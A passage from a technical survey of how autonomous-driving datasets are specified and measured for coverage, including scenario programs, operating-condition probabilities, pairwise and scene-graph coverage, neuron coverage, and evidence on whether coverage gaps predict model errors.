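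*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for driving systems built on this principle. It combines Scenic programs with 19 rules, which range from not hitting pedestrians to keeping passengers comfortable. The rules have priorities because they can conflict, as when a car has to leave its lane to avoid a fallen scooter rider. The benchmark has 200 programs for common situations, half of them with a pedestrian, and 27 for near-accidents based on Californian collision reports. The 100 common programs with a pedestrian come from 3,232 possible combinations of manoeuvres and positions. Every combination left out differs from a selected one in at most two of seven attributes.

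The researchers tested two driving agents, one that follows hand-written rules and one trained by reinforcement learning, with 30 settings of the open parameters per program. Depending on the agent and the type of scenario, 77% to 99% of runs broke at least one rule. Because the rules also cover matters such as comfort and lane position, these figures are not crash rates. The trained agent broke a rule slightly less often in the near-accident programs than in the common ones.

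A single program could reveal different failures. In one program, the tested car drives straight through a junction while an oncoming car turns left. With some parameter values, the tested car failed to yield and collided, and with others it swerved out of the drivable area. A fixed test scene would have shown at most one of these failures.

### Programs written by language models

Chang and colleagues used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to draft the near-accident programs. They gave it a one-paragraph summary of each collision report, an outline of Scenic's syntax and a few examples. Each draft took about 30 seconds, and most needed only minor corrections, typically to complicated positions or behaviours.

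Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *David vs. Goliath*, measured this ability more systematically. They asked 13 models to turn 30 descriptions into Scenic programs and compared 14 ways of prompting them. GPT-4o's results show how much the prompt matters:

| Material given to GPT-4o | Programs that compiled | Programs that produced a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0% | 0% |
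| Description and three examples | 37% | 20% |
| Description and three examples chosen for similarity | 67% | 60% |
| The same, with documentation and reasoning steps | 87% | 70% |

Running without errors is a weak test, however. A small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, did best on both measures, at 90% and 83%, but its scenes often lacked important objects or contained extra ones. When 11 researchers rated the results of five models, GPT-4o scored highest, with 52.8 out of 100, far below the 93.8 for the reference programs. Scores fell steeply as the scenes became more complex. All of these models are at least a generation old, so the figures are poor evidence of what current models can do.

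The raters saw each program's code and a video of a simulation. A video can show that a car is missing, but not that a range is too narrow or that rain is four times too likely. Anyone using such a program to generate a dataset therefore also has to check its distributions, by reading the code or by sampling many scenes and counting.

### Probabilities for operating conditions

To describe a whole set of operating conditions, the designer needs probabilities for hundreds of features that depend on each other. A table of every combination would be too large to write or maintain. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes a more manageable description, using automatic train operation as the example. The user states how often each value of a feature occurs on its own, which is often available from official statistics, and describes the dependencies separately.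 An algorithm then computes a joint distribution that fits both.

One dependency in the paper is that snow does not fall in warm weather. To take some invented figures, suppose that it is cold 30% of the time and warm 70%, and that it snows 10% of the time. The table compares three ways of combining them:

| Weather | Independent features | Independent features, warm snow rejected | Joint distribution that keeps the given frequencies |
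|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, snow | 3% | 3.2% | 10% |
| Cold, no snow | 27% | 29.0% | 20% |
| Warm, snow | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Warm, no snow | 63% | 67.7% | 70% |

Rejection removes the impossible scenes, but it also cuts the share of snow from 10% to 3.2%. The same can happen in a Scenic program whenever a requirement rejects some values of a feature more often than others. The frequencies in the finished dataset then differ from those in the code. Wiesbrock's approach preserves the specified frequencies when possible. If it were cold only 5% of the time, no distribution could satisfy the rule and have 10% snow, so the algorithm could only find the closest approximation.

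The user specifies looser dependencies as a curve and a noise level, which determines how closely the values follow the curve. Temperature, for example, tends to peak around midday. The separate frequencies of temperature and time of day may come from a weather service, but the curve and the noise level can easily be guesses. They matter because separate frequencies do not determine how often two conditions occur together. Statistics on fog and on the height of the sun, for instance, do not determine how often fog coincides with a low sun, which may be the combination in which a camera fails. Wiesbrock suggests checking such assumptions against measured correlations.

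### When the probabilities are wrong

Some probabilities in scenario programs come from data. Fremont and colleagues' library for scenes in the video game Grand Theft Auto V uses real statistics on car colours, and designers can also fit a program to recorded traffic. Many other distributions are uniform because nobody had a better estimate.

A uniform distribution is still a substantive assumption, because designers can make different quantities uniform and each describe their choice as neutral. In line 8 of the program above, the distance to the car ahead is uniform between 5 and 30 metres, so about 60% of these cars are more than 15 metres away. Another designer might instead make the car's apparent size in the image uniform over the sizes that correspond to those distances. Since apparent size is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the distance, only about 20% of the cars would then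 be more than 15 metres away.

Such choices also affect test results, just as the mix of day and night images affected the detector's recall. In Wiesbrock's example, a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs scores 94% on a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, and 86% on one with 100 cats and 900 dogs. In Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, it would score 90.7%. If testers know the proportions of each class that a model will encounter in use, they can reweight their results afterwards to match.

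The right distribution for training is less clear. Wiesbrock wants training data to match the operating conditions too, because unbalanced data leads to systematic errors. Fremont and colleagues deliberately make rare and difficult scenes more common, so that the model has enough of them to learn from. A designer can write one program that generates scenes about as often as they occur on the road, for measuring accuracy, and another that generates hard scenes more often, for training.

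A mistaken hard constraint does more damage than a mistaken probability. If a program makes a scene ten times too rare, a large enough sample still contains it, and reweighting can restore its share. But if a requirement forbids the scene, no sample contains it, so reweighting can't restore it. In one version of the snow rule, Wiesbrock groups "chilly" weather with warm weather and so aims to exclude snow from it, although wet snow can fall slightly above freezing. A rule that pedestrians always stay on pavements and crossings would seem just as reasonable, but it would exclude the scene in which an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona.

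## Measuring how much of the feature space a dataset covers

A scenario program defines which scenes can occur, but a sample drawn from it can still miss the rare ones. Recorded datasets have no such program. In either case, engineers can check what a dataset contains by dividing each feature into a few values, such as sunny, cloudy and rainy for weather, and counting the combinations that appear.

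Covering every combination is rarely possible. Twenty conditions with three values each have 3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401 combinations, and rendering one image of each at one image per second would take about 110 years. For this reason, Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, argue for a weaker target derived from hardware and software testing. The dataset only has to contain every combination of values for each pair of conditions, or for each set of three.

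### Counting pairs and triples

A dataset's k-way coverage is the share of all feasible combinations of values for k features that appear in the dataset. Engineers call it pairwise coverage when k is 2.

*Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example. The weather is sunny, cloudy or rainy, the road surface is stone, mud or tarmac, and the road is straight or curvy. There are 9 pairs of weather and surface, 6 of weather and shape, and 6 of surface and shape, which makes 21 pairs, or cells. An image of a sunny, straight stone road fills three cells and an image of a rainy, curvy tarmac road fills three more, so together they cover 6/21, or 29%. Adding an image of a cloudy, curvy mud road raises the coverage to 9/21.

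For the 20 conditions with three values each, the number of cells depends strongly on k:

| k | Cells | Images needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 3 |
| 2 | 1,710 | 9 |
| 3 | 30,780 | 27 |
| 20 | 3,486,784,401 | 3,486,784,401 |

There are 1,140 ways to choose three conditions out of 20, and each choice has 27 combinations of values, which gives 30,780 in total. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka print 10,260 by mistake. The last column gives a lower bound on the number of images needed for full coverage, because any k conditions have 3ᵏ combinations and one image can show only one of them. But each image fills 190 pairwise cells, one for each pair of conditions, so a dataset with full pairwise coverage can be very small.

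The case for stopping at pairs or triples comes from ordinary software, where interactions among a few components cause nearly all failures. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) cite this finding in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, but note that a learned model's faults may not be reproducible, so testing a combination once may not be enough.

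Weights address this problem. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka let experts give each value a whole number as its weight. Multiplying the weights of the values in a cell gives the number of images that the cell requires. If rain has weight 3 and a curve has weight 2, the dataset needs six images of rainy curves. Coverage then becomes

Σ min(images in cell, images required) / Σ images required,

where both sums run over all feasible cells. A dataset with 50 rainy curves gets credit for only six, so it cannot use them to make up for a lack of sunny curves.

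Coverage counts only feasible cells, because a dataset could never reach 100% if impossible ones were included. Experts rule out impossible cells with constraints written as logical formulas, much like the hard requirements in a scenario program. In one of the paper's examples, three conditions with three values each have 27 combinations, and a single rule excludes six of them. A dataset that fills three cells then has a full-combination coverage of 3/21 instead of 3/27, even though its images are the same. When two teams report different coverage, the first thing to check is whether they used the same constraints.

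### A road with 69 pairs

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka tried their method on data for a model that detects cars ahead. They described each scene by six conditions: the weather (sunny, cloudy or rainy), the shape of the road (straight or curvy), the number of lanes on the car's side (one or two), the lane the car is in, whether there is a car ahead, and whether there is an oncoming car.

The weather forms 6 pairs of values with each of the other five conditions, which makes 30. Those five conditions form ten pairs among themselves, each with 4 pairs of values, which makes another 40. One of these 70 pairs of values is impossible because a car can't drive in the second lane of a one-lane road, so 69 remain. The same rule cuts the number of combinations of all six conditions from 96 to 72.

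The researchers started with five randomly captured images and generated six more, one at a time, until they had covered every pair. With a free choice of all the images, seven are enough:

| Image | Weather | Lanes | Car's lane | Road | Car ahead | Oncoming car | New pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sunny | 1 | first | straight | no | no | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | sunny | 2 | second | curvy | yes | yes | 15 | 30 |
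| 3 | cloudy | 1 | first | curvy | no | yes | 11 | 41 |
| 4 | cloudy | 2 | second | straight | yes | no | 11 | 52 |
| 5 | rainy | 1 | first | straight | yes | yes | 8 | 60 |
| 6 | rainy | 2 | second | curvy | no | no | 8 | 68 |
| 7 | rainy | 2 | first | straight | no | no | 1 | 69 |

Six images can't cover every possible pair of feature values. Each type of weather would have exactly two images, one with one lane and one with two. The car must be in the first lane in the one-lane image, so it would have to be in the second lane in the two-lane image. No image would then show the car in the first lane of a two-lane road.

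That pair is still missing after image 6, when coverage is 68/69, or 98.6%, even though it is one of the most ordinary situations on the road. A high percentage therefore doesn't guarantee that the gaps are unimportant, unless someone has set the weights carefully.

Full pairwise coverage can also miss combinations of three or more conditions. The seven images include rain on a curve, a car ahead in the rain and a car ahead on a curve, but never all three together. A detector that misses cars ahead only on rainy curves would pass this test. The researchers' 11 images must also miss at least one combination of weather, road shape and the presence of a car ahead, because there are 12. They cover at most 11 of the 72 combinations of all the conditions. Three-way coverage would include every combination of three conditions, but could still miss combinations of four or more.

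### Choosing the next image

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka formulate the search for the scene that adds most to coverage as a 0-1 integer program, an optimisation problem in which every variable is 0 or 1 and all constraints are linear.

For each condition and each of its values there is a variable x, which is 1 if the new scene has that value. The x variables of one condition must add up to 1, since the weather can't be both sunny and rainy. For each cell that still lacks images there is a variable y, which should be 1 exactly when the new scene falls in that cell. In the pairwise case, a constraint links each y to the variables xₐ and x_b of the cell's two values:

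0 ≤ xₐ + x_b − 2y ≤ 1

If both values are present, the sum xₐ + x_b is 2, and the right-hand inequality forces y to be 1. If either is absent, the sum is at most 1, and the left-hand inequality forces y to be 0. The solver then maximises the sum of all the y variables, which is the number of cells that gain an image. Rules about feasible scenes become further constraints. For instance, the x for "one lane" and the x for "second lane" must add up to at most 1.

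In the example with 21 cells, 15 remain empty after the first two images. A sunny, curvy stone road would fill only two of them, because the first image already shows a sunny stone road. A cloudy, curvy mud road would fill three, the maximum, because each scene has only three pairs of conditions. Several other scenes would also fill three, and the program ranks them all equally.

The method also treats all unfilled cells alike, whatever their weights, although the researchers suggest favouring the heavier ones. Because it finds the best single image each time, the whole series can be longer than necessary. Once it has the values for an image, a plug-in sets up the scene in the CARLA simulator and takes a snapshot. A generative network can then make the picture look more realistic.

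### How hard the computation is

Exact coverage of full combinations is #P-hard to compute when there are constraints, because the denominator is the number of feasible combinations, and counting those can be as hard as the counting problems in control improvisation. The task is easier for a fixed k, because the number of cells grows only polynomially with the number of conditions, and each cell only needs a check that at least one legal scene falls in it. A satisfiability solver, which looks for values that make a logical formula true, can do this check. Pairwise coverage of 20 three-valued conditions takes at most 1,710 checks. Without constraints, every cell is feasible and the computation takes polynomial time.

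Finding the best next image is harder. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka prove that it is NP-hard for three-way coverage, even without constraints on scenes. They start from 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of clauses with three variables each. The clause "x or not y or z", for example, fails only when x = 0, y = 1 and z = 0. They turn the variables into conditions and mark each failing combination as a cell the dataset has already filled. A new scene then fills an empty cell for every triple of conditions exactly when it avoids every failing combination, which means it satisfies every clause. Any method that always finds the best next image would therefore solve 3-SAT.

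NP-hardness means that a polynomial-time method for this problem would give one for every problem in NP. No such method is known, but NP-hardness does not prove that the integer program needs exponential time. It also concerns only the worst case. The pairwise program for the road example has 13 x variables and at most 69 y variables, which is tiny for a modern solver. Without constraints, an algorithm can find the smallest set for one-way coverage in polynomial time by repeatedly adding scenes made of values not yet covered.

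### Comparing a test set with a training set

Set-difference coverage compares two datasets with each other instead of comparing one with a list of everything feasible. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) credits the idea to Lanus and colleagues. In the definition that Cody and colleagues use, with pairs as the combinations, it is

SD(test, training) = (pairs in the test set but not in the training set) / (pairs in the test set).

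The name is misleading because a higher value means less coverage. The value is 0 if the training set contains every pair in the test set and 1 if it contains none of them.

Suppose the training set has two images, a straight road on a clear day and a straight road on a rainy night. The test set has one image, a straight road on a rainy day. The pairs of values in the test image are day with rain, day with straight, and rain with straight. The training set contains all three individual values and the last two pairs, but not day with rain, so SD(test, training) = 1/3.

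Swapping the two datasets gives a different number. The training set has six pairs, and the test set lacks four of them, so SD(training, test) = 4/6. This is the share of training pairs that are missing from the test set, whereas SD(test, training) is the share of test pairs that are missing from the training set.

Cody and colleagues measured the difference in both directions between upright handwritten digits, used for training, and rotated ones, used for testing. They described each image by its digit, whether the digit has a closed loop, how much ink it contains, and which of 25 regions it falls into when a neural network compresses it. At a rotation of 90 degrees, 9% of the pairs of these values in the rotated images were missing from the upright ones, while 28% of the pairs in the upright images were missing from the rotated ones. The first figure measures how much of the test set is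 new, so reporting the second by mistake would overstate the novelty about threefold.

The choice of features mattered at least as much. Rotating an image does not change which digit it shows and hardly affects its loops or ink, so the researchers added the compressed regions as a feature that depends on rotation. The whole difference between the two datasets therefore comes from this feature, the only one without a plain meaning.

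Set-difference coverage does not require a list of feasible combinations, which is useful for recorded data because the constraints may never have been written down. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) uses it to find combinations that appear in the unlabelled data but not in the labelled data. Like unweighted k-way coverage, however, it ignores how often each combination appears. A training set with one image of rain by day counts as covering that pair, even if the test set has thousands of such images.

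### Spreading points evenly over continuous features

Distance, angle and brightness vary continuously. An engineer can divide them into bins, but the measured coverage then depends on where the bin edges are. If the edges are at 15 and 30 metres, cars 14.9 and 15.1 metres away fall in different bins, while cars 15.1 and 29.9 metres away share one.

Discrepancy measures evenness without a fixed set of bins. Scale each of d features to run from 0 to 1, so that N scenes become N points in a d-dimensional unit cube. Take any box B that has one corner at the origin and its sides along the axes. If the points were perfectly even, the share of points in B would equal its volume. The discrepancy (strictly, the star discrepancy) is the largest departure from this over all such boxes:

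D = sup over B of | (points in B)/N − volume of B |

With two features, the box in which both are below 0.5 has an area of 0.25. If it contains 4 of 10 scenes, the difference between its share of the scenes and its area is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15, so the discrepancy is at least 0.15.

The Halton sequence is a simple recipe for points with low discrepancy. It uses a different prime number as the base for each feature. To get the coordinates of point i, write i in each base, reverse the digits and put them after the point. In binary, 6 is 110, which becomes 0.011, or 3/8. In base 3, 6 is 20, which becomes 0.02, or 2/9. The first six points for two features are:

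| i | In base 2 | First coordinate | In base 3 | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 10 | 1/4 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 11 | 3/4 | 10 | 1/9 |
| 4 | 100 | 1/8 | 11 | 4/9 |
| 5 | 101 | 5/8 | 12 | 7/9 |
| 6 | 110 | 3/8 | 20 | 2/9 |

Each new point falls in a gap between earlier ones. Cutting the first feature into halves and the second into thirds gives six cells, each containing exactly one of these points. The same is true of any six consecutive points in the sequence. An engineer scales each coordinate to the range of its feature. If the first feature is a distance between 5 and 30 metres, the first three scenes have distances of 17.5, 11.25 and 23.75 metres. The engineer can stop at any time and still have a fairly even set, whereas an unfinished grid leaves a whole region empty. Tools that search for failures use Halton points for the same reason.

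With many features, the method loses much of its advantage. For N random points, discrepancy typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. For Halton points in d features, it is at most a constant times (log N)ᵈ/N. This bound eventually shrinks faster, but N can have to be very large first. With ten features, (log N)¹⁰/N keeps rising until N reaches about 22,000, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for smaller datasets.

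A bound can be pessimistic, but the problem is also visible in the points themselves. Ten of the 14 variables in Dreossi and colleagues' generator are continuous, and using the first ten primes as their bases means that two of the bases are 23 and 29. If these are the bases for contrast and colour, each of the first 22 pictures has coordinates i/23 and i/29, where i is the picture's number. Contrast and colour therefore rise together, and none of these pictures combines low contrast with strong colour. It takes 667 pictures to put one in every cell of a 23 by 29 grid. Shuffling the digits before reversing them breaks up such patterns, but no arrangement of a few hundred points can fill a ten-dimensional cube, because splitting each feature in half already gives 1,024 cells.

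Low discrepancy also means that the points are close to uniformly distributed, so it depends on how the designer measures each feature, as do the uniform ranges in a scenario program. If the designer then discards illegal scenes, the guarantee for boxes no longer holds for the remaining points.

### Coverage of relations between objects

A fixed list of features works badly when the number of objects varies. If the list records only the number of cars, a picture with three cars queued ahead has the same entry as one with a car ahead, another alongside and a third approaching. The list could also record each car's position, but then swapping the first car with the second would count as a new scene.

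A scene graph avoids this by recording relations. Its nodes represent things such as cars, lanes and traffic lights, and its directed edges represent relations such as "is in" or "to the left of". One node represents the ego vehicle. *Closing the Gap between Sensor Inputs and Driving Properties*, by Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, also gives each node a kind and each edge a relation type, and allows both to have attributes, such as a speed. Their plug-in for the CARLA simulator takes the graph directly from the simulator's state, so its objects and lanes are correct. An earlier tool that extracts graphs from camera images assumes that every road has three lanes, and it also makes perception errors. Coverage measured on recorded images is therefore only as accurate as the model that extracts the graphs.

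Raw graphs are too detailed to count, since hardly any two would match. Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues (2024), in *S3C*, simplify them first and treat all images with the same simplified graph as one class. In the notation of Toledo (2025), in *SD4AS*, f is the function that turns an image into its simplified graph, T is the dataset and A is the set of possible graphs. The coverage is

|{f(x) : x in T}| / |A|.

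The choice of f involves a compromise between coverage and detail. If f records only the number of other cars, up to five, there are six classes, and six images can cover them all. If it also records whether each car is in the same lane as the ego vehicle, to the left or to the right, and whether it is within 10 metres or farther away, there are six types of car. Scenes with up to five cars then fall into 462 classes. A dataset will cover a much smaller share of these, but the gaps will be more informative.

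The size of A is usually a guess. For example, one of the 462 classes has five cars within 10 metres in the ego vehicle's own lane, where they would not fit. It is hard to list all such impossible classes, so Toledo uses an overestimate of A, as software testers often do. The resulting coverage is too low, and its maximum is unknown. It can still rank datasets that use the same f and A, but a dataset with 40% coverage may be close to complete or far from it. The method also extends to video, but with 462 classes per frame, two successive frames have 213,444 combinations.

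Scene graphs can also show whether a dataset tests a particular traffic rule. The rule "if a red light controls the car's lane, the car must brake" is true of every image without a red light, so a car could satisfy it on thousands of images without facing a red light. Toledo describes a logical language for writing such rules as queries on scene graphs. The language can fully express 87 of the 114 sections of Virginia's driving code that apply to automated cars. Running only the "if" part of a rule over a dataset finds the images that test it. *Tree Based Scenario Classification* (2024) also uses logical formulas, defining features over recorded drives. Because these formulas can refer to time, they can capture manoeuvres such as a left turn as well as static features.

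Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, use a list of typical situations, so they don't have to estimate A. Their graphs link road users that follow each other, travel side by side or approach from opposite directions, within limits such as 100 metres for a leading car. They drew up 18 small patterns with two to five road users and searched the graph of every scene for each pattern. This search, known as subgraph isomorphism, is NP-hard in general but runs in reasonable time on graphs of this size.

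They compared 17,000 recorded scenes from six American cities with 2,050 scenes of simulated traffic in CARLA:

| Pattern | Recorded scenes | Simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle follows another | 31.8% | 42.3% |
| Opposite traffic at a junction | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Cut-out at a junction | 8.2% | 0.3% |

In a cut-out, the car ahead leaves the lane and exposes whatever was in front of it. The simulated data has only about six scenes with a cut-out at a junction. The simulation script randomly varied vehicle types, speeds and lane changes, but evidently that was not enough to produce realistic junctions. Even patterns that were common in both datasets could differ in their details. For example, a vehicle travelling beside a following pair rarely had a speed between 12 and 15 metres per second in the simulation.

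These figures compare frequencies, so they can reveal a shortage that would be missed by a test that only checks whether a pattern is present. Such a test would count cut-outs at junctions as covered by the simulated data. But the comparison can find gaps in the simulated data only where the recorded data fills them, and only in listed patterns. The 18 listed patterns accounted for 62% of the nodes in the graphs.

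To avoid relying only on the list, Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to turn each graph into 192 numbers, so that similar scenes lie close together. An engineer could then look for regions with many recorded scenes and no simulated ones. But the training treats slightly altered copies of a graph as equivalent, including copies with some relations randomly deleted. Scenes that differ in one important relation may therefore end up close together, and the engineer has to look at examples to learn what a region contains.

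Counting relations also requires deciding how many examples are enough. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) counts parts of scenes, or sub-scenes, in driving data from Boston and Singapore. A vehicle ahead of the ego vehicle occurs 24,571 times in the Boston data and 19,539 times in the Singapore data. Coverage falls as the required number of examples rises, and the paper sets that number at the average count over all combinations of sub-scenes. This makes the two cities comparable, but an average taken from the data doesn't show that either city has enough examples to train a safe planner.

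### Coverage inside the network

All these measures describe the scenes in a dataset, whereas neuron coverage is the share of a particular neural network's neurons that the scenes activate. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a counterpart to code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs. Code coverage is of little use for neural networks, because almost any input runs all the code. In most of the systems tested in the paper, a single random input achieved 100% code coverage but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

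A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one input in the test set T:

neuron coverage = |{n : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / number of neurons

In one illustration, a picture of a red car activates five of a network's eight neurons, so coverage is 5/8, or 62.5%. If a second picture activates two of the same neurons and one new one, coverage rises to 6/8.

The result depends on the threshold. *DeepGauge* (2018) objects to using the same threshold for all neurons because their typical outputs differ widely. With a threshold of 0.5, a neuron whose output varies between 0 and 0.2 can never count as covered. *DeepGauge* and later papers propose finer criteria, such as dividing each neuron's output range into sections. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues apply k-way coverage to neurons by treating each one as a condition that is either on or off. A layer of 256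 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ possible on/off combinations but only 130,560 pairwise cells.

Neuron coverage needs no list of features, so it can respond to a visual difference that no expert thought of. But it requires access to the network, which a customer who buys a perception model may not have, and retraining changes the result even if the test set stays the same. It is also hard to act on, because a gap is just the number of a neuron that stayed inactive, while a gap in pairwise coverage might be "rain on a curve", which an engineer can render or film. Pei and colleagues fill gaps in neuron coverage by adjusting the pixels of an existing image until the neuron responds, under constraints such as changing only the brightness. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) cites doubts about whether raising neuron coverage is a meaningful goal.

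## Whether coverage predicts where a model fails

Engineers measure coverage because they hope that gaps in a dataset predict errors in the model. Their argument comes from software testing, where there is good evidence that failures mostly involve only a few interacting factors. They assume that the same is true of errors in learned models, which is doubtful. If it is true, a test set with every combination of a few feature values would expose most errors, and a training set with the same combinations would prevent most of them.

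### The few-factors argument

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) counted how many conditions must hold at once to trigger a failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is set to 20 minutes, the number is two. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, 109 had records detailed enough to count the conditions. Testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws in those 109 cases, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In an early Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and no failure needed more than six. Testing pairs was less effective on the planning software of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, where it detected over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

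If the pattern holds, far fewer tests are needed. Twenty inputs with ten values each have 10²⁰ combinations, but about 20,000 tests can include every combination of values for any four inputs. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls the pattern the interaction rule and recommends testing all four-way to six-way combinations, though this doesn't guarantee finding every defect. According to Mühlenstädt and Bause, coverage arguments in autonomous driving usually stop at single factors or at interactions of two or three.

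Kuhn and colleagues state that testers have to divide a continuous input into classes and assume that if the system works for one value in a class, it works for all of them. This assumption matters for images. The argument also depends on a faulty combination causing a failure every time it appears.

### Faults that appear only some of the time

Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that many faults in traditional software cause a failure every time the triggering conditions occur. A perception model might instead miss 5% of the cars on rainy curves. Each test image of a car on a rainy curve would then have a 5% chance of producing a miss, and a tester would need 59 such images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the model missed 30% of the cars, nine images would be enough. Even then, a single miss would not show that rainy curves are to blame, because the model might miss cars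 just as often elsewhere.

How often a combination appears also matters in training, since one example may be too few to influence the model. In a pilot study with classical learning algorithms and one dataset, Lanus and colleagues found that when some combinations appeared much more often than others, performance sometimes got worse and sometimes improved. Standard measures of a feature's importance did not predict the effect, and adding data did not always remove it.

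A model can also fail because many features each add a small error. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian when a score is above zero. The score starts at 1, and each of ten adverse conditions, such as glare or a dark coat, lowers it by 0.15. Any six conditions together leave the score at 0.1, but a seventh makes it negative, and the detector misses the pedestrian. Even a test set with every six-way combination of conditions might not include this failure.

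Something similar may have happened in the *SeFaR* experiments on a driving network. If lighting and traffic-light poles acted independently, their separate failure rates imply that changing both would cause failures in 48% of tests. The observed rate was 51.3%, so there is little sign that the two interact. When the whole background could change, the network failed about 90% of tests. Six or seven independent features, each causing failures in 30% of tests, would be enough to explain that rate.

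A learned model can be right about combinations it has never seen. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found that this depends on the variety of combinations in training rather than on the amount of data. They also proved that a model can generalise perfectly from few combinations if it represents each input as a sum of separate parts, one for each concept. A combination missing from training is a weaker predictor of error in models that come closer to this structure.

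### Rotated digits

Cody and colleagues also used their rotated digits for an early test of whether coverage and errors are related. They trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits, then tested it on 1,000 other upright digits and on 10,000 digits at each of six rotations. Their four features were digit, loop, ink and region. The regions came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images.

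| Rotation | Accuracy | Test pairs missing from the training set | Training pairs missing from the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.99 | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 0.95 | 7% | 4% |
| 30° | 0.75 | 5% | 6% |
| 45° | 0.44 | 10% | 9% |
| 60° | 0.27 | 7% | 15% |
| 75° | 0.20 | 7% | 25% |
| 90° | 0.17 | 9% | 28% |

Accuracy falls steadily as the last column rises, and Cody and colleagues conclude that coverage correlates with error. But the last column counts pairs that are in the training set and missing from the test set, which would not obviously cause mistakes. Pairs that are only in the test set would be a more plausible cause, but their share stays between 5% and 10% while accuracy drops from 0.95 to 0.17. Anything that grows with rotation, including the angle itself, would correlate with error in this experiment. The correlation also disappeared when the researchers left out the autoencoder's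 regions, the only feature that depends on rotation.

A comparison of images at the same angle is more convincing, because it holds the rotation constant. Cody and colleagues called an image uncovered if at least one of its six pairs of values was missing from the training set. The last column of this table follows from their counts and accuracies:

| Rotation | Accuracy, covered images | Accuracy, uncovered images | Uncovered share of images | Uncovered share of errors |
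|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.96 | 0.81 | 2% | 7% |
| 30° | 0.76 | 0.51 | 4% | 7% |
| 45° | 0.49 | 0.18 | 17% | 25% |
| 60° | 0.31 | 0.10 | 21% | 26% |
| 75° | 0.24 | 0.09 | 25% | 29% |
| 90° | 0.21 | 0.09 | 32% | 35% |

The network did much worse on uncovered images at every angle, so missing pairs help identify hard images, but they identify only a small part of the errors. At 30 degrees, 93% of the errors were on images whose pairs all appeared in the training set. At 90 degrees, the uncovered images contained 35% of the errors, compared with about 32% expected for a random selection of the same size.

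The researchers also tried a looser rule, under which one uncovered image makes its whole region uncovered. The gap at 30 degrees shrank to 0.80 against 0.69, and at 75 and 90 degrees the network did slightly better on the uncovered images. The region alone therefore predicts failure poorly, and combining it with the other features adds information. However, one of those features is the correct digit, and the loop feature follows directly from it. Engineers can therefore use the method to pick out the harder part of a labelled test set, but not to identify a new image as hard when they don't know its label.

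### Choosing training images by coverage

Cody and colleagues next compared two training sets. One had 9,000 digits rotated by 15 degrees, and the other had 4,000 digits at each of 0, 15 and 30 degrees. Both networks reached 99% accuracy at 15 degrees. On 30,000 digits rotated by 30, 45 and 60 degrees, the results were:

| Training set | Uncovered test images | Accuracy, covered | Accuracy, uncovered |
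|---|---|---|---|
| 15° only | 1,337 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 0°, 15° and 30° | 232 | 0.85 | 0.23 |

Overall accuracy rose from about 73% to 85%. The researchers attribute this to better coverage, but the second training set was also a third larger and included one of the test angles. The study seems to have used only 10,000 images per angle, so some of the 30-degree test images were probably in the training set as well. Among test images with pairs that the first training set did not cover, the first network got about 940 wrong. The second network gave about 3,500 more correct answers in total, so at least 70% of the gain came from images that the first training set already covered.

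In a third experiment, Cody and colleagues adapted the upright-digit network to rotations of 60, 75 and 90 degrees by training it further on a few rotated images. Training only on uncovered images brought no improvement, and mixing 50 or 100 of them into a random sample lowered the network's final accuracy. They suggest that isolated edge cases distort the network's boundaries between digits. Mixing in images chosen by the looser rule, which takes them from whole regions, gave better results than the random sample alone. The description suggests that these images were added to the random sample rather than replacing part of it, so part of this advantage could come from having more data.

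*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* reports a similar pattern on six small datasets of tables rather than images. In active learning, an algorithm repeatedly chooses which unlabelled examples people should label next. The researchers scored each example by the number of combinations it would add to the labelled set, up to six-way, with less weight for larger combinations. They chose examples while training a random forest, then reused the labels to train two other kinds of model. The scores below are medians over the six datasets, normalised so that higher is better:

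| Method of choosing | Random forest | Decision tree | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.455 |
| Most missing combinations | 0.160 | 0.344 | 0.534 |
| Most disagreement and uncertainty among three models | 0.797 | 0.622 | 0.854 |
| Missing combinations × model's uncertainty | 0.779 | 0.798 | 0.908 |

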